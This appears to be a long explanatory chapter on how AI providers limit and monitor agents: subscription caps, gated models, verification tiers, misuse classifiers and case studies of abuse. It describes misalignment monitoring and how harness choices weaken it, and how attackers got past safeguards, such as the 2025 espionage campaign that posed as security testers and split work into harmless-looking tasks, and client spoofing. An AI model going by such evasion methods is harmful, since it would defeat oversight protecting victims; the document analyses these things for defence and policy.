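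Anthropic added weekly caps to its paid Claude plans in August 2025, on top of limits that reset every five hours. It said some subscribers were running Claude Code continuously in the background and others were sharing or reselling accounts. It expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. A weekly cap limits only the amount of use, but it restricts an agent that runs all night better than a per-minute limit does, because such an agent may never be especially busy in any one minute.

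Outside harnesses that used a subscriber's login created a further problem because they also drew on the plan's allowance. The login relied on OAuth, a common way to let a program act under a person's account without giving it the password. VentureBeat quoted a developer who estimated that a month of heavy Claude Code use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices, compared with $200 for Anthropic's top plan.

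### The dispute over Claude subscriptions

On 9 January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside harnesses that used subscription logins. The best-known was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that had identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness." The tighter safeguards also banned some subscribers automatically, which Anthropic admitted was a mistake. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had lifted all the known bans.

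Shihipar's explanation was mainly that outside harnesses produced unusual traffic and did not send the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which made it harder for Anthropic to fix bugs, answer complaints and manage rate limits. He told developers to use the API and invited the makers of outside tools to contact him. Many users suspected that the real reason was money. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Another developer thought a polite error message was a gentle response to people abusing their plans.

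OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that OpenCode would work with OpenAI to let subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use their plans inside OpenCode. PiunikaWeb reported that OpenCode quickly released a version that accepted ChatGPT Plus and Pro plans, and that some Claude subscribers cancelled and moved their work elsewhere. OpenCode also launched its own $200 plan, which reportedly reached models through a business API. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a post on a personal blog, reports that around February OpenAI extended Codex subscriptions to two more outside harnesses, OpenHands and RooCode.

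*Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* also reports that in mid-February Google restricted some people who subscribed to its most expensive Gemini plan because they had connected their accounts to OpenClaw. OpenClaw, which Claude subscribers also used, is a free, open-source assistant that can browse the web, answer messages, manage a calendar and run code for its owner.

A few days later, Anthropic updated its documentation to state that using subscription logins "in any other product, tool, or service" broke its terms. After an outcry from developers, Anthropic said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex. The written rule was clear, but users of OpenClaw and similar tools had reason to think that Anthropic would not enforce it against them. In March, OpenCode removed its built-in support for Claude logins.

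On 4 April, Anthropic began charging subscribers separately for using Claude through OpenClaw, but did not ban it. The company gave less than a day's notice that Claude plans would stop covering this use at noon Pacific time, and said it would extend the rule to other outside harnesses in the following weeks. Engadget's *It's no longer free to use Claude through third-party tools like OpenClaw* reported that users could continue by buying a bundle of extra usage or using an API key. The Decoder noted that people who bought a bundle could still log in with their Claude accounts.

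The company softened the change with a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. According to longform.social, subscribers could claim it until 17 April and spend it on Anthropic's apps or outside tools, and the company discounted bundles by up to 30%.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason. He wrote that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products. The Next Web (2026) put the API cost of running one OpenClaw agent for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000.

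That estimate looks high for a single agent with good caching. Running the agent in the earlier example nonstop for 24 hours on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that costs more per token than Opus 5.5, would cost about $157 with caching and $886 without. A badly designed harness, or an agent that started several others, could reach The Next Web's range. But even at $157 a day, two days of use would cost more than a $200 monthly plan. API prices include whatever profit Anthropic makes, so its loss would be smaller than these figures suggest, but the basic argument about capacity still holds.

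Critics accused Anthropic of using its control of the model to favour its own tools. Garry's List, an opinion site, compared Anthropic and Google to the music industry fighting file sharing, and pointed out that OpenCode was growing quickly when the block took effect. Its project page had gone from 39,800 stars (a measure of popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub) to 71,900 in a month. Anthropic's Claude Code competes directly with OpenCode, and after the block only Claude Code could use the cheap allowance.

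The disagreement is partly about what a subscriber has bought. Critics see the plan as a fixed amount of model use that subscribers can use in any program. If so, the weekly cap already protects Anthropic, and banning outside harnesses only gives Claude Code an advantage. Anthropic sees the plan more like a buffet, priced by what an ordinary customer eats. Its current terms say that the advertised limits "assume ordinary, individual usage". Outside harnesses may also use the cache less efficiently, which would make the same work cost Anthropic more. Both sides could be right, since a rule that saves capacity can also weaken a competitor. But Anthropic could have protected its capacity more neutrally by charging heavy users the same in every harness, including Claude Code.

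Anthropic announced a separate credit for agent use in May and reversed that decision in June. Neither change altered the rule for outside developers. Vexa, a software company that keeps a copy of the rule in its documentation, recorded on 9 July that Anthropic still did not permit these developers to offer Claude logins or send requests through their users' plans. Anthropic then added its ban on such services to its main usage policy, effective 12 November, so it can now suspend an account for breaking that policy.

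Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, subscription logins are now for ordinary use of Anthropic's own apps. The plans' advertised limits are also based on individual use of the Agent SDK, its kit for building agents, so subscribers have some room to run agents they write for themselves. A company that sells an agent to others needs an API key or an account with a cloud provider.

The dispute shows that a provider can quickly make a popular kind of agent more expensive to run. It probably did little to slow the use of such agents overall, because OpenAI was offering a flat-rate alternative within days of the first block. Anthropic also did not ask whether anyone had tested OpenClaw with access to a person's messages and calendar, and anyone who pays for the tokens can still give it that access and leave it running all night on Claude.

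## Withheld features and restricted models

Rate limits restrict how much an agent does but barely affect what it can do. To limit an agent's abilities, a provider has to change what it sells. It can leave a feature such as tool calling out of its API, run the feature on its own servers, or attach conditions to it. It can also withhold a whole model from most customers. Builders can write their own version of most missing features, but not of a missing model.

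### How Auto-GPT managed without tool calling

With tool calling, the API returns the model's choice of tool in a fixed format that a program can read. Builders can make agents without this feature. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, an open-source agent, on 30 March 2023, when the chat models in OpenAI's API could only take in and return text. OpenAI added tool calling on 13 June, under the name function calling.

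Auto-GPT filled the gap with its prompt, which listed commands for searching the web, reading pages, writing files, running Python programs and starting further copies of the model. The prompt also included an instruction to answer only in JSON, a text format for labelled data, with one field for the model's thoughts and another for a command and its arguments. If the model answered with the command to write a file, a file name and some text, the harness extracted these, ran the matching function on the user's computer and put the result into the next prompt. OpenAI's servers only returned text. For memory, Auto-GPT stored notes outside the model and added the relevant ones to later prompts.

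Models sometimes broke the format, for instance by putting a friendly sentence before the JSON. A harness can detect this kind of error, because the answer fails to parse, and send the request again. If one answer in ten fails to parse and the errors are independent, an agent that stops at the first failure has about a 0.5% chance of finishing 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰). With up to three attempts at each step, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%, and the agent finishes 50 steps about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). The retries add only about 11% to the number of requests.

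A harness can't as easily catch a command that is readable but a bad idea. Many Auto-GPT users saw it repeat searches or lose track of its goal. Tool calling probably wouldn't have fixed this, because the main weakness was the model's planning. Without tool calling, builders had to do some extra work and their agents were somewhat less reliable, but they could still connect GPT-4 to the web and let it run code.

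Much the same is true of computer use, in which a model operates a computer by clicking and typing. Anthropic offered it to builders in October 2024, OpenAI in March 2025 and Google in October 2025. Builders who didn't want to wait could write a harness that numbered the links and buttons on a web page and asked the model to pick a number. This method works badly for programs whose controls appear only as pixels, so a delay to computer use holds builders back more than a delay to tool calling does.

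Persistent memory is easier to add, since a harness only has to save text files and let the model read them. How much an agent gains from these files depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in the card game Slay the Spire, file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times more than it improved the older Opus 4.8's.

A few features do depend on the provider because they require access to the model's internals. The main one is fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights using the builder's own examples. OpenAI is closing its self-service version in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. Organisations that had never used it lost the option in May 2026, those without a fine-tuned model in recent use lost it in July, and the rest cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Google removed the last tunable model from its Gemini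 API in May 2025 but kept the feature in its enterprise cloud. By then, Anthropic had offered it only for a small, older model through Amazon Bedrock. Long instructions and examples in the prompt can achieve some of the same results, and few agents need fine-tuning in order to act.

### Features that run on the provider's servers

A provider that hosts a feature itself can record what the agent does with it and stop the agent if necessary. OpenAI has moved far toward hosting features itself with its Agents API, which entered public beta in September 2026 and runs the Codex harness for the builder. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, agents could operate a browser on the company's servers within three weeks, and in October they became able to run on a schedule and arrange their own follow-up work. OpenAI also added an optional reviewer model that month, which approves or denies some of an agent's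 requests to use tools.

Hosting would make some pacing rules much easier to enforce. Agents on the new service have sessions, which are hard to piece together from ordinary API traffic, so OpenAI could impose the periodic time-outs that Shavit and colleagues suggested. So far it has mostly used the service to make long unsupervised runs easier. A cautious provider might want to be slow to introduce agents that schedule their own work and get their permissions from another model.

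Google's Gemini API has offered hosted Google Search and a Python sandbox since 2024, similar to Anthropic's hosted search and code sandbox. A builder who dislikes the logging can connect a different search service and run code on a rented server. Even OpenAI's Agents API lets builders host the sandbox on their own infrastructure. OpenAI then still runs the harness but no longer controls the machine that executes the code.

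### Conditions on the interface

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026, and allowed tool calling only through its newer Responses API. There, OpenAI checks agents' work for signs of misalignment, meaning that the model is pursuing aims its users didn't intend, and can stop a conversation for review. Astra also works through the older Chat Completions API, but without tool calling. A builder could still run an agent there by using Auto-GPT's method of picking commands out of the model's plain-text replies. This would be awkward for a modern agent, and OpenAI might notice it, but limiting tool calling to the Responses API doesn't prevent it.

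Builders have no such way around hidden reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, but the company has shown builders at most a summary of that text since it released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. Anthropic and Google also provide summaries for many of their models. With Gemini 3, in November 2025, Google began requiring builders to send back an encrypted record of the reasoning when they returned a tool's result. Hiding the reasoning makes a model harder for rivals to copy, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do, and it deprives careful builders of information that would help them supervise the agent.

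Providers can also ask who is behind a request. OpenAI lets builders attach a code for each end user, and in June 2026 it added a dashboard that shows blocked requests by code. Anthropic's API has a similar optional field. Builders assign the codes, so a careless or dishonest builder could give every user the same one.

In April 2025 OpenAI also introduced organisation verification, an identity check for builders who want access to some of its advanced models and features. Someone from the organisation had to submit a government-issued identity document, and the same document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. These requirements make it harder for a banned builder to return under a new name. But verification took a few minutes, and OpenAI did not ask about the builder's agent.

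### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Withholding a model is a stronger measure because a harness can't make up for a large gap in ability. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with harnesses that gave them extra tools. Fable 5 finished the game with a harness that only showed it the screen.

In April 2026, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. It was concerned that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

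Builders couldn't get round the restriction through a cloud reseller. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that only organisations on an allow-list could use the model through Bedrock, with priority given to open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

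A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these requests to Opus 4.8, which is less capable, and the user is told. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

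Most builders therefore got nearly all of Mythos's abilities about two months after Anthropic first restricted them. Fewer than 5% of early Fable sessions triggered the switch to Opus. For the 5.2 versions, released later in the year, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of agentic scientific research. The factory purchasing agent from the earlier example could run on Fable unchanged. Anthropic's restriction slows a few dangerous kinds of work but does not affect other new agents.

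The restriction also depends on how well the classifiers resist attack. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which it defines as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all such attacks and aims to make them slow and costly. It also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

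On 12 June, a US government export control directive forced Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, then widened access in several ways. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that customers could use the model inside Claude Security, Anthropic's own security product, and that it would later be available in partners' tools. The next general model, Fable 5.1, could find software vulnerabilities for any customer but not develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. In October, Anthropic opened applications for Mythos 5.1 to security teams and independent researchers.

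About six months passed between the first limited release and when an individual with a passport and a paid plan could apply. By then, a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, had scored 67.6% without its safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber skills, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Because Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to everyone, the company now relies on classifiers to restrict abilities that it had limited to an allow-list in April.

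### Who qualifies for verified access

OpenAI took a similar approach. In April 2026 it expanded a limited pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI products. In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table compares them with the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

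| Tier | Who can apply | What the provider checks | What the tier unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on several models, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Separate approval, with stronger verification and access controls | GPT-5.6 Cyber and fewer refusals on Astra |
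| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and the security work planned; organisations also attest to account security | Malware analysis, incident response, validation of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing, background checks on staff, controlled devices and networks | Penetration testing, exploit development |
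| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | The same security controls and more, and an in-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |

OpenAI combined these tiers with a delay when it released Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was delaying Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. The public version came out 24 days later with OpenAI's standard safeguards, which make it refuse advanced cyber requests. Those safeguards also apply to Blue members, who can switch to a less capable model if Astra refuses their work. Only Red members get a version of Astra that refuses less. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, for which even Red members need further approval.

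Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25. In its developer console, every administrator counts towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. An in-house red team, which attacks its employer's systems, must show that each test is authorised in advance and provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted report. Neither company's help page gives the number of applicants admitted to the current tiers.

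According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may reject an applicant if it cannot confirm the organisation's identity or fears that a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. At the time, it aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By December, its target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand was delaying Red Team Access decisions.

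Both companies have separate programmes for biology. Anthropic originally planned to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. It developed the programme with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. By late November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic describes the members as vetted but doesn't say how many there are. OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, which became generally available to approved organisations in September. OpenAI added a GPT-6 version in October. Within those organisations, only authorised users may use the model, and only for internal research.

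Builders who want to sell an agent to others face the strictest rules. OpenAI bans Daybreak in customer-facing products and directs companies to a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI engineers help them build and validate the product and its safeguards. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product. In October it accepted applications only for managed services, in which the builder's own staff use Claude and give customers finished work. It now also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

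Anthropic requires an applicant with a product to explain what the product does, who uses it and how. This requirement resembles the pre-launch review that OpenAI abandoned in 2022. It is probably the closest any provider now comes to pacing the agents that outsiders build, but it covers only cyber work.

For internal use, Anthropic mostly checks people and organisations. It asks who will use the model, for what work, and how they protect their accounts, but it doesn't ask for tests of the harness. A verified security firm could therefore give Mythos several months of memory and leave it running all weekend. The network controls that Anthropic requires in its two higher tiers might limit what such an agent could reach if it went wrong.

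These programmes also hinder defenders. Axios reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that attackers will increasingly use AI at great speed, so defenders need strong models before that happens. If so, slow vetting could help attackers who already have another model, such as an open-weight one. This is a good reason to vet defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to drop vetting, since an attacker would benefit from the same model.

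### When providers retire models and tools

A provider can also remove something that builders already depend on. OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a hosted tool for assembling agents, in October 2025. On 3 June 2026 it announced that the tool would close, and its deprecation page set the shutdown for 30 November. One builder who used Agent Builder for several clients complained on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), that running the backend without OpenAI would make the tool "economically unviable".

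OpenAI recommended that builders move to either workspace agents in ChatGPT or its Agents SDK, a software kit for agents that builders run themselves. The SDK gives OpenAI less control than before, because the agent's loop runs on the builder's servers instead of OpenAI's.

Builders usually get months of notice before a provider retires a model or service. OpenAI gave users of its Assistants API, an earlier service for building agents, a year's notice before it closed in August 2026. It gave about three months' notice for its first computer-use model, which it shut down in July, and recommended a newer general model. In its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. But it gave only three months'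 notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which will close on 14 January 2027, and its deprecation page lists no safety or compliance reason. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice for its public models.

Retiring a model could slow builders who lack the time or money to rebuild their agents, but it can also put untested agents into use. For example, builders whose agents run on OpenAI's o3 have to switch to another model by 11 December 2026. OpenAI announced this in June, but GPT-6.1 Sol, the replacement it now recommends, came out only on 29 September, which leaves 73 days to test a harness with a much newer model. OpenAI advises builders to run typical requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. This would reveal worse answers, but it could easily miss what a more capable model might do with a payment account or a shell during a long run.

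## Detecting forbidden agent traffic

Which traffic looks suspicious depends on what the customer has bought. Providers price subscriptions for a person, who reads, pauses and sleeps. If a subscriber's account sends requests at a steady pace for three days, a program is probably sending them, and the subscriber may be breaking the rules. Automation is weaker evidence of this than it used to be, because subscribers can now leave Claude Code or Codex working alone for long stretches. The provider therefore also needs to know whether the requests come from its own app.

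The API is built for programs, and they send nearly all of its traffic. A bank's fraud checker and a criminal's phishing tool can call the same model at the same rate through the same software library. The provider has to work out which agent is calling, whom it works for and what it is doing, mostly by inference.

### Signals from the account to the network

Some signs of forbidden use appear before an agent has done anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes networks that opened thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. In one case, an account was opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used, and its logins came through the same relays as those of a banned group of accounts. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Many honest people use private email addresses, for example.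 When several signs occur together, Anthropic can require the customer to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks don't help when a criminal steals an API key from a genuine customer, because the name, card and account history are all real.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids some of these patterns. Customers may not automate account creation, use several accounts to avoid detection, or return after a ban through a different account. Anthropic can therefore act on the pattern without first proving what the accounts were for.

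The client software is a second source of evidence. A program usually names itself in each request, but another program can send the same name, as OpenCode did to pass as Claude Code until January 2026. Outside harnesses then began to receive an error saying that the login was "only authorized for use with Claude Code", according to augmentedmind's post *The End of the Claude Subscription Hack*. The post, one builder's reading of the change, says that Anthropic now ties subscription logins to the genuine client and treats missing diagnostic data as a warning sign.

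A provider can also recognise a harness from the text it sends, because its standing instructions and tool definitions change little between runs. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek searched its own customers' requests for strings that identified harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then secretly relayed some of those customers' requests to Claude. But builders may use any harness they like on an ordinary API account, so a provider that recognises the harness learns what kind of product is sending the requests but little about whether the use is allowed.

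Providers rely on classifiers to screen individual requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, mainly to catch dangerous biology and chemistry. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have helped the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity better. The application described the dangerous work openly, so a classifier could recognise it from the text. Many harmful jobs include no such description. For example, a request to check whether a password works could come from a burglar or from the owner of the building.

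For those jobs, the provider has to look at the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI's misalignment checks on the Responses API do this, but what they can do depends on the builder's harness, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*. If the harness uses one of three methods that preserve a conversation's context, OpenAI can recognise later requests as part of that conversation and stop the agent. Otherwise, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can send an alert, but it does not stop the agent automatically.

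OpenAI sends the alerts to builders who have set up an address to receive them (*Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*). The builder knows what the agent's tools do, so it can often judge an alert better than OpenAI can. Of the systems that providers describe publicly, this one comes closest to watching for an untested agent that goes wrong, because it can raise an alert even when the builder means no harm.

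Finally, a provider can compare accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting answers to train another model. Anthropic linked one group of accounts by their shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing.

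### From a flagged request to an investigation

The chikungunya case shows how automatic blocking and human investigation can work together. The classifier had already blocked the exchanges, and a purely automatic system could have stopped there. Anthropic's staff looked further because the application placed the work at a military research institute. They found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in regions where Anthropic does not sell Claude. Anthropic then banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the traffic's origin.

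Investigators also improve the automatic systems. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic confirmed the tip, removed the account, and built detectors for similar behaviour. A classifier trained only on earlier cases might have missed the propaganda, since much of it read like ordinary local journalism.

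Grouping accounts helps investigators find who is behind them. Anthropic uses what it calls behavioural fingerprinting to recognise coordinated use, and it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Bans alone don't always stop the traffic. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

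OpenAI describes a more automatic procedure for risky GPT-5 requests. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days later, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. It can act sooner against an individual user. It may first delay a streamed answer while it runs more checks. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier that the builder assigned to that user.

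### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest customers if abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to abusers, and its detector catches 95% of those accounts but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 95 abusers' accounts and about 5,000 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would belong to abusers.

More generally, let *p* be the share of accounts that belong to abusers, *s* the share of abusers that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged accounts that belong to abusers is

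*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the provider automatically banned every flagged account in the example, it would shut out about 53 honest customers for each abuser. Catching all 100 abusers instead of 95 would hardly change this ratio. For even half of the flagged accounts to be abusers, the detector would have to flag only about one honest account in 10,500, instead of one in 200.

Agents add to the difficulty because they send so many requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 100,000. At two requests a minute, the fifty-step agent from the discussion of rate limits would make 86,400 requests in 30 days of continuous use. If the errors are independent, it has about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99999⁸⁶⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58). OpenAI reduces this problem by waiting for repeated high-risk requests. But harnesses resend their history at every step, so one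 innocent phrase could trigger the classifier repeatedly, and a provider that counted each alarm separately would count the same mistake many times.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second detector with the same accuracy examined the 5,095 flagged accounts and its errors were independent, it would flag about 90 abusers and 25 honest customers, so about 78% of the accounts it flagged would belong to abusers. In practice the errors probably overlap, since a security tester hired to break into a company's network will look like an attacker to both detectors.

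Investigators can also use links between accounts to raise the share of abusers among the accounts that the detector examines. If they first narrow the search to 1,000 accounts connected to a banned network, and all 100 abusers are among them, the same detector finds 95 abusers and wrongly flags only four or five other customers.

People can review the rest, but slowly. At 20 minutes each, 5,095 accounts would take about 1,700 hours, or a week's work for more than 40 people. Meanwhile, bans on the real abusers could come too late. Providers therefore have reason to match the severity of their response to the strength of the evidence. If OpenAI delays an answer by a few seconds, a false alarm barely affects an honest user. A block on an individual's code is much more serious, because OpenAI says it cannot currently lift one.

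Mistakes can be slow to undo. OpenAI lets users mark a response when they think a check was wrong, but this does not immediately remove checks on their account. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer claimed that OpenAI had closed an organisation's account after Codex wrote commands for moving the customer's own servers. Nobody in the thread confirmed the cause, but mistakes seem likely in this kind of work because administrators and intruders use many of the same commands.

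A provider may reasonably accept more false alarms when the possible harm is very large. Refusing a hundred innocent questions about a virus might be worthwhile if it also stopped one attempt to make a weapon. It is harder to justify closing a hundred companies' accounts for the same reason, especially when the provider could refuse the questions and leave the accounts open.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

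In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data.

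The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software gave separate copies of Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The campaign was eventually detected because of its sustained activity. At its peak it made several requests a second, far faster than a person could, and it sent Claude much more data than it got back as text. This imbalance would be a poor test by itself, because ordinary agents also send a model far more than they get back. The fifty-step agent sends 118 times as many tokens as it receives.

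Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. It acknowledges that the deception worked long enough for the group to launch its attacks. The group also used Claude Code, which Anthropic can monitor more easily than an outsider's harness.

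### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to train models on Claude's answers without permission. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

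Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Such a sudden, coordinated switch is useful evidence because unrelated customers rarely change models on the same day.

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had publicly responded by the time it was published. Anthropic competes with them and used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so its account is not neutral, but it has some support. Anthropic says other companies saw the same behaviour on their own platforms in some cases, and Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

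Anthropic described larger campaigns in a threat report published on 10 September 2026 (date from The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and attributes distillation to seven Chinese companies. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July, over nine times the total it had disclosed in February. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

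Anthropic gives both an amount of traffic and a number of accounts for four of the companies. Dividing the traffic by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how busy each account was.

| Company | Traffic that Anthropic counted | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 exchanges through one pipeline in 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
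| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

The fifty-step agent would make 2,880 requests a day. Even at the peak, an average Alibaba account sent less than a third as many requests as this one ordinary agent, and an average Moonshot account sent fewer than many people type. Limits on individual accounts would have missed these campaigns, so Anthropic could find them only by connecting the accounts.

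### How long other operations lasted

The September report also covers fraud, hacking and propaganda. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common abuse is, and they leave out any abuse Anthropic failed to detect. The report rarely gives both the date an operation began and the date Anthropic noticed it, but several cases show how long abuse could continue. One hacktivist, a hacker with political aims, attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. A group of extortionists used one stolen key for about three weeks.

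In one intrusion, extortionists went from a stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A detector that needs weeks to identify misuse with confidence can prevent the next attack but is too slow to stop one like this. Anthropic did better against propaganda because it could see operators planning and writing their material before publishing it. It stopped several of these operations before they had built an audience.

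The case most like an ordinary agent business was a Chinese app studio with more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 Claude personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio had told these people that every match was human. Its instructions to Claude read like those of a normal role-play product. The fraud was in what the studio told its customers and how it charged them, and neither was visible in the conversations. Most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks that Anthropic often disrupts for other reasons. A studio with a normal account and the same instructions might have been much harder to find.

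### Where the provider's view ends

Resellers make it hard to identify users by their accounts. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. One network controlled over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other people's requests. Sometimes users don't know which model is answering them. According to Anthropic, some Moonshot customers believed they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model when their requests were going to Claude.

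Resellers can also sell the conversations they save. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude to use for training. Monitoring SenseTime's own accounts would not have revealed where that material came from.

A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of the customer's requests. A classifier can still check each request as it passes, but if it flags one, investigators cannot review the account's earlier requests. The platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service, and its users continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans. The platform's operator regained access within days and later worked from consumer subscriptions under new identities.

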